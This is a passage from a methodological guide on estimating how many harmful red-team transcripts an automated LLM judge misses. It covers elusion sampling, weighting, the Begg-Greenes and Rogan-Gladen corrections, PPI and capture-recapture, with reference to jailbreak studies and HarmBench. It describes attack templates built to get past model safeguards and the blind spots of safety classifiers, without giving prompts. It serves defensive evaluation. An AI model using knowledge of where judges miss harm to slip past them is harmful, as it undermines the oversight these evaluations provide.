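The three estimates add up to 193 misses. A standard error of 49 gives a 95% interval of roughly 96 to 290, but the usual formula is unreliable here because the estimate for the largest stratum rests on a single miss. About a third of such samples would contain no short English misses. The formula would then give that stratum an estimate and a variance of zero, even though the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 94 misses. A team with such a sample should report that upper bound alongside the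 total.

A team that mainly wants to compare strata needs a third allocation. It would read about 26 short English transcripts, 219 non-English and 255 long ones, which would give each of the three elusion rates a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. These figures include the correction for transcripts already read, because reviewers would cover over two-fifths of the long stratum. The standard error of the total would roughly double, to about 100, because the team would read only 26 of the 7,000 transcripts in the largest stratum.

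Equal precision in percentage points is also a poor goal when the rates differ this much, since an error of 1.4 points is tolerable for a rate of 9.5% but makes an estimate of 0.5% useless. To reduce each standard error to a quarter of the stratum's rate, the team would need to read about 2,190 short English transcripts, 264 non-English and 122 long, again with the correction for transcripts already read. The team has to decide before sampling whether it wants a good estimate of the total, a comparison between strata or an accurate rate for one stratum.

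To turn a stratum's misses into a false-negative rate, the team also needs the number of confirmed findings in that stratum. If 43 of the 320 confirmed findings were long transcripts, the judge would have missed 57 of 100 harmful long transcripts, or 57%, compared with 37.5% overall.

### Sampling by judge score or disagreement

A team can also define the strata by the judge's score, then read more of the transcripts just below the cut-off and still scale its count up to the whole pile. It can also run a second judge over the pile and concentrate on the transcripts it flags.

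Suppose a second judge flags 1,000 of the 9,600 discarded transcripts, and these contain 120 of the 192 misses. If the team reads 250 of the flagged transcripts and 250 of the other 8,600, it should find about 30 misses in the first group and 2 in the second. A simple random sample of 500 would contain only about 10 misses, but stratifying would reduce the standard error of the estimated total only from 60 to about 54, because each miss found in the larger group adds about 34 to the estimate. Under Neyman allocation, the team would read only about 147 of the flagged transcripts and 353 of those that both judges passed, which would reduce the standard error to about 50.

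Reading only the disagreements would be even worse. The team would estimate the 120 misses there but not the 72 that both judges passed, so it would put the false-negative rate at 27% instead of 37.5%. In the jailbreak study described earlier, Bin Safi excluded an early pilot of 20 replies from the results, partly for a similar reason. All 20 came from cases on which three judges had disagreed, and 12 of them came from one part of the boundary with evasive replies, while 54 comparable replies went unsampled.

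Letting the judge's confidence decide how much to read is risky. If the judge gives probabilities, a score near 0 or 1 implies that the labels in that band hardly vary, so Neyman's formula assigns the band few reviews. Liu, Zou and colleagues tried this on the 19 AttributedQA systems. Compared with proportional allocation, the mean squared error fell for 13 systems, by as much as 49.5%, but rose by 71.7% for one. In that system's top band, the automatic scores were almost 1, but people found only 77% of the answers supported. The method had cut the band's quota from 25 labels to 5. If a red team's judge were confidently wrong about some kinds of harmful transcript, the team would likewise read very few transcripts from the band that contained the misses.

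A cautious team can keep its allocation closer to proportional. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds 0.75 to each stratum's estimated standard deviation before dividing the budget. Since the standard deviation of a yes-or-no label can't exceed 0.5, no stratum's sampling rate is more than about 1.7 times another's, apart from rounding. In the Neyman example, the rate for long transcripts is over four times that for short English ones. The paper's method still reduced the mean squared error by up to 28% compared with simple random sampling, but it was tested on benchmarks with checkable answers, not on harm labels.

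Sampling strata at different rates for human reading saves the most when the judge predicts human ratings well in some strata and badly in others. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) reaches this conclusion for a design that combines a judge's ratings with a smaller number of human ones.

### Weighting each miss by its chance of selection

A team doesn't need strata to sample unequally. It can give every transcript its own chance of selection, as long as it records that chance and never sets it to zero. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator then counts each miss in the sample as one divided by its chance of selection:

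misses ≈ sum, over the misses in the sample, of 1 ÷ π_i

where π_i is the chance that transcript i ends up in the sample. A miss with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts as 10, standing for itself and nine others like it. In a stratified sample, π_i is n_h ÷ N_h for every transcript in the stratum, so this gives the same answer as the stratified formula.

Forgetting the weights can badly distort the result. In the Neyman sample above, reviewers found 19 misses in 500 transcripts. Treating this as a simple random sample would give an elusion rate of 3.8%, or 365 misses in the pile, which is nearly twice the true number. It would also give a false-negative rate of 53% instead of 37.5%. These estimates are too high because the sample over-represents the strata with the most misses. A sample that over-represented the safest transcripts would lead to an underestimate.

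An unweighted sample can still be useful for testing a judge on a range of cases. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) spreads the items for human checking across the judge's score levels so that borderline cases are well represented. According to the paper, the resulting figures describe the judge's reliability on this sample, not its average agreement over the whole output. A red team that samples this way has to weight its results before estimating misses.

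Online platforms use unequal sampling to measure how often users see rare, policy-violating posts. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system that is more likely to select posts with higher risk scores. The system never uses the score as a label, so a mistaken score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. It uses the closely related Hansen-Hurwitz estimator, which suits sampling where the same item can be drawn more than once. The estimator divides each finding by the item's chance of selection on a single draw, then averages over the draws.

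*When to Stop Reviewing in Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Li and Kanoulas, 2020) applies both estimators to the search for relevant documents. Software ranks the N documents by predicted relevance, and the chance of drawing the document at rank r on each draw is proportional to log(N ÷ r). Among 9,600 transcripts, the 100th would be about 6.6 times as likely to be drawn as the 4,800th. Li and Kanoulas also tried using the software's predicted probabilities directly, but this did not work well enough.

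Weights also make an estimate sensitive to harmful transcripts that were unlikely to be selected. If a sampled transcript had a 1-in-500 chance of selection and turns out to be harmful, it alone adds 500 to the estimated number of misses. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* reports that methods with a separate weight for each item did no better than simple random sampling, because a few items with very low chances of selection dominated the result. Stratified sampling limits this problem because every transcript in a stratum has the same weight.

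Bin Safi's human labels show how far weights can vary in a jailbreak study. Annotators labelled 99 replies from one set of 900 and 89 from another, oversampling replies that the main judge had called compliant or evasive. The weights ranged from 1 to 35.8, and the study gives the effective sample sizes as 59 and 33. By the weighted human labels, 27.1% of the first set and 28.2% of the second were compliant, while the judge's figures on the same samples were 16.5% and 14.9%.

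A common formula for effective sample size, which reproduces the 33, is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. It assumes that the weights are unrelated to how much the labels vary. The Neyman sample estimates the total as precisely as a simple random sample of about 740, but the formula gives it an effective size of 377, which would suggest that the design wasted a quarter of the reading. The team should calculate the standard error from the stratified variance formula instead.

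### The Begg-Greenes correction

So far, reviewers have read every flagged transcript. When a judge flags thousands, they may read only some of them, and they will usually read a larger share of the flagged transcripts than of the discarded ones. The result is verification bias, as in the medical screening example, and the standard remedy is a correction by Begg and Greenes, which treats the test result as the stratum. Cronin and Vickers used it to reach their corrected sensitivity of 57%. For a judge, the formula is

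sensitivity ≈ F × a ÷ (F × a + D × b)

where F is the number of flagged transcripts, a is the harmful share of the flagged transcripts that people checked, D is the size of the discard pile, and b is the harmful share of the discarded transcripts that people checked.

Suppose the team checks 200 of the 400 flagged transcripts and finds 160 harmful, then checks 500 of the 9,600 discarded ones and finds 10 harmful. Pooling the checked transcripts without weighting gives a sensitivity of 160/170, or 94%. Weighting each group by its size gives (400 × 0.8) ÷ (400 × 0.8 + 9,600 × 0.02), or 62.5%. Reading only half of the flagged transcripts adds little uncertainty to this estimate. The estimated number of harmful transcripts among them has a standard error of about 8 (allowing for the half that reviewers have read), compared with about 60 for the estimated number of misses.

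The correction assumes that, among transcripts with the same judge label, the decision to check one did not depend on whether it was harmful. Random selection guarantees this. If reviewers checked discarded transcripts because a colleague had found them suspicious, b would be too high and the correction would overestimate the number of misses. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* likewise explains that a medical test's predictive values, which correspond to precision and one minus the elusion rate, are unbiased when the decision to verify depended only on the test result, but not when it also depended on other information about the patient.

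If the team knows what else influenced the choice of transcripts to review, it can adjust for that too. For example, if reviewers read a larger share of the long transcripts, the team can apply the correction separately to long and short ones and add the results. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the method to three screening tests, which would correspond to three judges. Each of the eight combinations of yes and no verdicts then becomes a stratum, and the team would need human labels for every combination that occurs, including the one in which all three judges labeled the transcript benign.

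The correction cannot make up for a small sample of discarded transcripts. In the screening example from Cronin and Vickers, the biopsies found 5 cases among the patients with normal scans. Finding 2 instead would have raised the corrected sensitivity to 77%, finding 1 would have raised it to 87%, and finding none would have raised it to 100%. They also discuss a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it found no false negatives. A single false negative would have reduced the figure to 70%. In their simulation of a screening study with 5,000 patients, the test's estimated overall accuracy was right on average, but when only 10% of the patients had a biopsy, the 95% intervals contained the true value 77% of the time.

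### When transcripts come in clusters

Red teams often put many harmful requests into the same attack template, a reusable wording meant to get past the target model's safeguards. A judge that misses the harm in one transcript is likely to miss it in others from the same template. Ten misses from ten templates therefore provide more evidence about the judge than ten misses from one template.

Clustering matters when the team samples templates first and then reads several transcripts from each, or when it wants to know how the judge would perform on new templates. If the team draws individual transcripts at random and wants only the number of misses in this pile, the earlier formulas still apply, however similar the transcripts are.

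The standard adjustment is the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective sample size = n ÷ design effect

Here m is the number of transcripts per cluster and ρ is the intra-cluster correlation, the share of the variation that lies between clusters. If ρ is 0, clustering has no effect. If ρ is 1, all transcripts in a cluster have the same label, so reading more than one adds no information.

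*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people chatbots mention, provides a measured value. Its authors collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and found a correlation of 0.258. The design effect was 5.90, so the 2,400 answers were worth about 407 independent ones. If a team selected templates at random from the running example's discard pile and read 500 transcripts in all, the same correlation would have these effects:

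| Templates | Transcripts read from each | Design effect | Effective sample size | Standard error of total misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 1.0 | 500 | 60 |
| 100 | 5 | 2.0 | 246 | 86 |
| 25 | 20 | 5.9 | 85 | 146 |
| 10 | 50 | 13.6 | 37 | 222 |

Reading 50 transcripts from each of 10 templates produces a standard error larger than the 192 misses the team is trying to estimate. The correlation for judge errors may differ from 0.258, so the team should calculate it from its own labels. The correlation can be much higher when items are nearly identical. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of maintenance advice, generates about 45 questions from each rule, and the correlation averages 0.896. The design effect is about 40, which leaves an effective sample of about 130 questions. At 75% accuracy, the 95% margin of error grows from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

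The design effect is an approximation that works best when the clusters are of similar size. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calculates the standard error directly from the labels:

clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1 ÷ n²) × sum of (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

The sum covers every ordered pair of different items i and j from the same cluster, s_i and s_j are their labels (1 for a miss and 0 otherwise), and s̄ is the average label. When items in a cluster tend to have the same label, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Another method, the cluster bootstrap, draws whole clusters at random with replacement, recalculates the estimate and repeats this thousands of times. Bin Safi used it for the 900 replies in each set, which came from combining 100 harmful requests with nine attack styles. Only the requests were resampled, so the intervals reflect how results might change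 with new requests but not with new attack styles.

When samples are clustered, it is also important to state whether a rate counts prompts or responses. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines a result from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. The developers sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. Treating each prompt as one observation gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts. The share of harmful responses among all 1,640 is unknown because the card doesn't report how many responses were harmful. The same distinction matters for a discard pile with several attempts per request, since a judge could miss one harmful attempt and still flag another for the same request.

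## Theory: estimating misses from an existing labelled set or a second judge

Sampling the discard pile takes hundreds of new human labels for every exercise. Many teams already have a labelled set from earlier work that shows how often the judge errs, and reusing those error rates would take less labelling. Others have a second judge and could estimate the misses from how much the two judges' flags overlap. Both methods depend on assumptions that a random sample doesn't need and that often don't hold for red-team data.

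### The Rogan-Gladen estimator

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they screen a population with an imperfect test. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease, and worked out the adjustment. In triage terms, a judge flags harmful transcripts at a rate equal to its sensitivity and benign ones at a rate equal to one minus its specificity, so

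flagged share = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for prevalence gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the running example, the judge flags 4% of transcripts and has a sensitivity of 62.5% and a specificity of 99.16%. The formula gives 0.0316 ÷ 0.6166, or 5.12%, which is 512 harmful transcripts in 10,000. The judge misses 37.5% of those 512, or 192.

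The denominator is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags harmful and benign transcripts at the same rate. Any error in the numerator is divided by J, so a weak judge magnifies it.

If people have read every flagged transcript, a shorter formula will do. With C confirmed findings,

misses ≈ C × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ sensitivity

which gives 320 × 0.375 ÷ 0.625 = 192. Specificity drops out because the reviewers have already removed the false alarms.

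AI evaluations use the longer formula too. *AuAu* (2026), which tests language models for authoritarian leanings, calls it the "adjusted count" and reports the adjusted figures as its main results. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of a task, uses the adjusted figures only as a sensitivity analysis. Its main results are the unadjusted rate and a lower bound based on violations that a program can verify.

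That caution is reasonable when the labelled set is small. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, uses the example of an HIV survey of pregnant women in East Africa, in which 12 of 225 rapid tests (5.3%) were positive. An earlier validation study had found that the test detected 208 of 221 infections and wrongly flagged 1 of 32 uninfected women. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. If the validation study had found no false positives among the 32 uninfected women, the estimate would have been 5.7%, and if it had found two, the estimate would have been below zero.

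Suppose a red team's labelled set holds 200 harmful and 200 benign transcripts. Even if the judge's error rates carry over to the new corpus, the standard error of the estimated number of harmful transcripts is a little over 100, mostly because of uncertainty in the judge's specificity. On average, the judge would flag fewer than two of the 200 benign transcripts, and flagging one more or fewer changes the estimate by nearly 80. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for dividing the labels that would make nearly four-fifths of them benign here, but this only reduces the standard error to about 95.

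The shorter formula is much more precise. With 200 labelled harmful transcripts, its standard error is about 33 misses, compared with 60 for an elusion sample of 500. In theory, an old labelled set therefore gives a better estimate than fresh sampling, and nobody has to read the discard pile.

### When the old error rates do not carry over

Suppose the labelled set consists mostly of blatant cases, and the judge catches 90% of the harmful transcripts in it. With that sensitivity and the correct specificity, the formula gives a prevalence of 3.5%, or about 354 harmful transcripts, of which the judge missed about 35. The judge actually missed 192. The estimate doesn't look wrong, because 354 harmful transcripts are consistent with 320 confirmed findings.

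An error in specificity is easier to notice. If the labelled set gives a specificity of 96%, a judge would on average flag 4% of a corpus that contains no harm. The judge did flag 4%, so the estimated prevalence is zero, and any lower specificity makes it negative. A team with 320 confirmed findings knows that the prevalence isn't zero.

Some studies replace negative estimates with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses a classifier to find similar pairs of comments in peer reviews, sets its estimate to zero whenever the classifier flags fewer than 3.2% of pairs. Edwards and colleagues treat an impossible estimate as a possible sign that the validation data do not suit the new study. Readers cannot see that sign if a report gives only the zero.

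When harm is rare, an error in specificity changes the estimated prevalence far more than an equal error in sensitivity. In the running example, overstating specificity by half a percentage point raises the estimate by nearly 0.8 points, while overstating sensitivity by the same amount lowers it by only 0.04. Once a team has read its flagged transcripts, however, sensitivity is the only error rate that matters, and there is no warning if its value is wrong.

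Both failures come from assuming that the judge flags harmful transcripts at the same rate in the new corpus as in the old set, and likewise for benign ones. The proportion of harmful transcripts can differ between the two without violating this assumption. Lee and colleagues consider the assumption plausible because teams usually run the same judge with the same prompt on both. But the new corpus may contain different kinds of harmful transcripts, and some kinds are harder to recognise.

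Evidence from red teaming suggests that a judge's error rates often differ from one set of transcripts to another. The evaluator that Timm and colleagues validated missed 33% of true jailbreaks in biology but only 11.4% in cybersecurity. A team with 200 confirmed biology findings would estimate 26 misses using the cybersecurity rate, but 99 using the biology rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives reasons why error rates vary with the target model and the attack. In one earlier study, two judges often mistook a safe behaviour peculiar to Claude 2.1 for harm, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Attacks that append strings of nonsense characters may also produce confused replies that judges wrongly flag.

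*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows how much this can matter when comparing attacks. In one comparison, the researchers multiplied each attack's reported success rate by the judge's precision for that attack, and the attack with the highest reported rate ended up with the lowest adjusted rate. Like the precision correction that Gao recommends, their adjustment doesn't account for harmful transcripts the judge missed, so it can't replace the Rogan-Gladen estimator.

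The way a team built its labelled set can also distort the error rates. If people labelled a larger share of the flagged transcripts than of the discarded ones, the team has to apply the Begg-Greenes correction before using error rates from the set.

If a team has no suitable labelled set, Edwards and colleagues suggest trying a range of plausible values for the judge's sensitivity. With 320 confirmed findings, a sensitivity of 75% implies about 107 misses, and 50% implies 320. If the team can't narrow that range, it can only say that the judge missed between a quarter and half of the harmful transcripts.

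### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) avoids the problem by taking its labels from the corpus itself. The judge labels every transcript, people label a random subset, and the average gap between the two on that subset corrects the judge's overall figure:

prevalence ≈ flagged share of the corpus + (harmful share − flagged share) in the labelled subset

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proved that the method gives valid confidence intervals without any assumption about the model making the predictions, here the judge. The intervals are valid even if the judge is inaccurate, but a more accurate judge makes them narrower.

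Suppose the judge flags 400 of 10,000 transcripts, or 4%, and people label a random 500. That subset would contain 20 flagged transcripts on average, but this one contains 24. People find 19 of those 24 harmful, along with 10 of the 476 that the judge passed. The human labels alone give an estimate of 29 in 500, or 5.8%, which is too high partly because the subset contains too many flagged transcripts. PPI starts from the judge's 4% and adds the difference between the human and judge counts in the subset, (29 − 24) ÷ 500 or 1%, for an estimate of 5.0%.

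Plain PPI gives a less precise estimate than the human labels alone roughly when the judge's errors outnumber the harmful transcripts. In the running example, the judge makes 272 errors (192 misses and 80 false alarms) on a corpus with 512 harmful transcripts, so PPI helps. If the judge's true specificity were 96%, it would make about 570 errors, and the human labels alone would be more precise.

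Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this by adding a tuning parameter, λ:

prevalence ≈ harmful share of the subset + λ × (flagged share of the corpus − flagged share of the subset)

Setting λ to 0 gives the estimate from the human labels alone, and setting it to 1 gives plain PPI. The method chooses the value that minimises the estimate's variance, so it relies less on a judge that predicts human labels poorly. In the example, the best value is close to 0.77, which is the harmful share among flagged transcripts in the subset minus the harmful share among discarded ones. The estimate is then 5.18%, or 518 harmful transcripts.

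Treating the judge's two verdicts as strata gives the same answer. If 19 of 24 labelled transcripts that the judge flagged and 10 of 476 that it discarded are harmful, the corpus contains about 400 × 19/24 + 9,600 × 10/476 = 518 harmful transcripts. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, for yes-or-no labels, the best-tuned PPI++ is equivalent in large samples to an estimator built from the harmful share within each verdict.

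PPI++ adds little to ordinary triage. A team that has read every flagged transcript already knows exactly how many of them are harmful, and a random sample of the whole corpus would relabel some of them. With 500 labels, the standard error is about 71 harmful transcripts for PPI++, about 74 for plain PPI, and 60 for an elusion sample. PPI++ is more useful when a team can't read all the flagged transcripts, or when the judge gives scores. But in simulations with a three-level rating that was not linearly related to the human values, Chen and colleagues got narrower intervals by estimating the average human value separately at each level than with PPI++.

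### Simulations and the cost of sharing labels

Several recent papers test these corrections by simulating many studies in which the true rate is known. They measure bias, interval width, and coverage, which is the share of simulated studies whose interval contains the true rate.

Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity on 1,000 test items, with 200 labelled items for calibration. They ran 10,000 repetitions at each of 21 true rates between 0% and 100%. Intervals based on the judge's raw output almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where the errors cancelled. Rogan-Gladen intervals contained it close to the intended 95% of the time at all 21 rates.

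Chen and colleagues compared the methods on 2,000 items, with human labels for 1%, 5% or 10% of them. They varied the true rate from 10% to 90% and the judge's sensitivity and specificity from 60% to 80%. They ran each setting 1,000 times and computed 90% intervals. All the corrections had roughly the intended coverage, but the Rogan-Gladen estimator was noticeably biased with only about 20 labels, and its intervals were often wider than necessary. PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than plain PPI intervals. When sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

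The same ranking held on real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' replies. Chen and colleagues used 10% of the votes as labels and repeated the random split 1,000 times. The average PPI++ interval for a model's win rate was 27 to 30 percentage points wide. The Rogan-Gladen interval was 76 to 96 points wide, so it always contained the true value but ruled out few others.

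Triage judges usually have much higher specificity than these, which narrows the difference. With 500 random labels in the running example, the Rogan-Gladen standard error is about 1.4 times that of PPI++ and slightly larger than that from the human labels alone. Similarly, Lee and colleagues found that none of the seven judges they examined on Chatbot Arena data was accurate enough for the Rogan-Gladen correction to beat using the same number of human labels directly, although one judge was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

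Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer the Rogan-Gladen estimator, because the share of positives in the labelled set may differ from that in the corpus. In another simulation, they fixed the true rate in the test data at 50% and varied it from 25% to 75% in the labelled set, without changing the judge's error rates. This biased PPI but not the Rogan-Gladen estimator. The bias is large when harm is rare. If a team used PPI with an old labelled set that was half harmful, the average gap between human and judge labels would be 18 percentage points, and the estimated prevalence in the running example would be 22% instead of 5%.

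The disagreement between the two papers is mostly about where the labels come from. PPI suits labels drawn at random from the corpus, and the Rogan-Gladen estimator suits labels brought in from elsewhere, provided the judge's error rates are stable. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that PPI++ also needs stable error rates when its labels come from elsewhere. If it uses labels from one model's replies to estimate another model's rate, only λ = 1/J removes the bias, and with that value the formula becomes Rogan-Gladen.

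Fiedler then simulated a judge whose error rates differed between two models. Model B was truly 5 percentage points more accurate than model A, and he used one set of labels to correct the judge's scores for both. The judge's J was 0.3 for model A and up to 0.3 higher for model B. At the largest difference, the shared correction had more bias and worse coverage than the judge's raw output. PPI++ with separate labels for each model stayed close to the intended 95% coverage.

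The error was worse in a real case, where Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. According to the benchmark's answer key, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge and human-style labels for Qwen's answers only, the Rogan-Gladen estimate put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. PPI++ with labels for both models correctly put Gemma ahead but exaggerated the gap to about 15 points, and its interval narrowly excluded the true value.

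Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and reporting the difference with an interval. Sharing labels is hard to defend if the interval excludes zero, and may still be unsafe if it doesn't. For example, on mathematics questions the two models were practically tied and the difference in J was not statistically significant, yet the shared correction put Gemma 9 points behind, with an interval of 3 to 16.

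A red team may label replies from last year's model, measure the judge's error rates on them, and apply those rates to this year's model. If the new model's harmful replies are harder for the judge to recognise, harm can appear to have fallen when it hasn't. Checking for this requires labelling some of the new model's replies, which offsets part of the work saved by reusing the old labels.

### Capture-recapture with two judges

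Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them and releasing them. If 80% of a later catch carry marks, the original catch was probably about 80% of the fish. The same reasoning works for two people searching for the same things, and *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) develops it for two authors looking for papers to include in a literature survey. If A finds N_A items, B finds N_B and both find N_AB, then

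total ≈ N_A × N_B ÷ N_AB

Suppose the judge in the running example is judge A, with its 320 confirmed findings. Judge B flags 300 transcripts that people confirm as harmful, and A also flagged 240 of them. The formula gives 320 × 300 ÷ 240, or 400 harmful transcripts, which would mean A missed 80. The true total is 512, so A missed 192.

People have to confirm both judges' flags first, because only harmful transcripts count as captures or recaptures. False alarms can make up a large part of a judge's flags. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) ran eight evaluators on the same 1,040 replies. One of them, a keyword matcher, found 41 of the 48 successful attacks but also flagged 27 replies that people had labelled unsuccessful.

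The larger error comes from assuming that the judges miss things independently. A found 240 of B's 300, so the formula gives A a sensitivity of 80%, when it is really 62.5%. B's findings are a poor test of A if both judges find the same transcripts easy. Suppose, for example, that neither judge can recognise 112 of the 512 harmful transcripts, perhaps because they are in a language that both handle badly. On the other 400, A catches 80% and B catches 75%, independently. They would then find 320 and 300, with 240 in common, as above. The formula correctly counts the 400 recognisable transcripts but omits the other 112.

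*Estimating Omissions from Searches* warns of this problem, in which both searchers overestimate how thorough they have been because some items are much harder to find than others. The usual standard error does not reflect this overestimate. Here the standard error is about 6, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 389 to 411.

Language-model judges share blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they were accurate models or shared a developer or underlying architecture. That suggests pairing judges from different companies, but the benefit may be small. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which studied judges on human preference data, found that errors were about as correlated between providers as within them. Choosing a different type of judge may not help either. *Decision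 Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with specialised decision models and found that the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of the main decision model tested.

None of those studies used jailbreak transcripts, and the results for the eight evaluators in *What Counts as Attack Success?* are more encouraging. They disagreed on only 112 of the 1,040 replies, but these included 39 of the 48 successful attacks, so at most nine successful attacks can have escaped all eight. A second judge can help find misses even when its overlap with the first gives a poor estimate of how many there are. In the running example, judge B finds 60 harmful transcripts that A passed, and those are real misses however correlated the judges' errors are.

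If the judges tend to miss the same transcripts, the capture-recapture total is too low, so a team can treat it as a rough minimum. More complex versions of the method allow some items to be harder to find than others. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2024) uses one to estimate how many relevant documents reviewers have yet to find, and it performed well on several data sets in simulations. However, no method of this kind can count transcripts that every judge is certain to miss.

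Independence is guaranteed if the second "judge" is a random sample that people label. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) calls this an anchor stream and uses it to count disease cases that routine surveillance misses. The chance that the sample includes any given missed case is the sampling rate. If people label 5% of a red-team corpus at random and find 10 harmful transcripts that the judge passed, there are about 10 ÷ 0.05, or 200, misses in all, which is also the elusion estimate.

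### Labels needed and assumptions made

The table compares the methods on the running example, where the true number of misses is 192. In every row, people have already read the 400 transcripts the judge flagged. Where a method uses an old set, that set is assumed to contain 200 harmful and 200 benign transcripts. The standard errors apply only if the assumption in the third column holds.

| Method | Further human labels | Assumption | Standard error in misses | If the assumption fails |
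|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elusion sample | 500 from the discard pile | The sample is random | 60 | Bias in either direction |
| PPI | 500 from the whole corpus | The sample is random | 74 | Bias in either direction |
| PPI++ | 500 from the whole corpus | The sample is random | 71 | Bias in either direction |
| Rogan-Gladen with an old set | None | Sensitivity and specificity carry over | Just over 100 | Prevalence of zero if specificity appears to be 96% |
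| Confirmed findings with an old set | None | Sensitivity carries over | 33 | 35 misses if sensitivity appears to be 90% |
| Capture-recapture | Every transcript that only judge B flagged | The judges miss transcripts independently | 6 | 80 misses with the shared blind spot above |

All six methods also assume that the human labels are correct. The methods with the smallest standard errors have the assumptions that are hardest to defend, because a team can make its sample random but can't make a judge's error rates stable or two judges independent. A team that chose by interval width alone would choose capture-recapture and report 80 misses with great confidence.

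An old labelled set is still useful if the team tests it against a few new labels. Suppose the old set puts sensitivity at 90%, which implies about 35 misses in the discard pile. A random sample of 250 discarded transcripts should then contain about one miss. If it contains five, the old rate is almost certainly wrong, because that many would turn up only about three times in a thousand if the rate were right. A pile with 192 misses would produce five on average. The team can then discard the old rate and use the 250 labels as the start of an elusion sample whose final size it fixed beforehand.

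## Experiments: judges tested on human-labelled sets

Researchers test judges on meta-evaluation sets, which are fixed sets of transcripts that people have labelled. Every judge grades the same transcripts, and the researchers can count its misses against the labels instead of estimating them. But the count depends on how they chose and labelled the transcripts. One classifier missed 3% of the harmful replies in one set and 12% in another.

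### Building a set: the HarmBench example

In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built the set that Gao later used. To check a classifier they had trained to score attacks, they picked about 600 replies from many target models under many attacks. Roughly two-thirds of the replies respond to self-contained requests, and the rest to "contextual" requests, which refer to an accompanying text.

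The researchers used their classifier's verdicts to pick a mix of positives and negatives. About 270 of the 596 replies in Gao's copy (45%) are harmful by the human labels. A random sample of 596 transcripts from a corpus in which 5% are harmful would contain only about 30 harmful ones, too few to measure recall well.

Balancing a set by a judge's own verdicts can make that judge's recall look too high, for the same reason that checking mostly flagged transcripts does. In Gao's test, the HarmBench classifier flagged 315 replies and passed 281, of which 7 were harmful. It caught 97% of the harmful replies. But many attacks produce a much smaller share of flagged replies. In the full HarmBench results, the average success rate was about 54% for the strongest attack and 17% for the weakest. If the classifier's flagged and passed replies contained the same shares of errors as in the labelled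 set, the Begg-Greenes correction would put its recall on the weakest attack at about 87%. This estimate is rough because an earlier version of the classifier may have been used to select the labelled set.

Each reply's reference label is the majority vote of three annotators, which prevents ties on yes-or-no labels and removes many individual mistakes. If each annotator independently mislabels 10% of replies, the majority is wrong on 2.8%. Even that error rate matters when a judge is good. The majority would wrongly label about 9 of the roughly 326 benign replies as harmful, and a perfect judge would appear to miss all 9, more than the 7 that the HarmBench classifier appears to miss. With one annotator per reply, a perfect judge would appear to miss about 33.

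Labelling 596 replies three times each takes as much work as labelling 1,788 replies once. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) presents a method for choosing between more items and more raters per item. Extra raters don't help, though, if they all overlook the same harm, and if the judge overlooks it too, the test counts the judge's verdict as correct. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a project in which Stanford psychiatry specialists labelled replies about suicide and self-harm, because the average annotator may miss some of the unacceptable ones.

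The HarmBench rules settle many ambiguous cases in advance. A reply counts as harmful if it does what the request asked, even with warnings, or if it clearly tries to but contains mistakes, such as code that doesn't run. Vague or very short replies count as benign, as do replies that only discuss the harmful behaviour. The rules also treat as benign most replies that aren't in English, and harmful replies that do something other than what the request asked. A red team would probably want to know about these last two kinds, but on this set a judge that labels them benign is correct.

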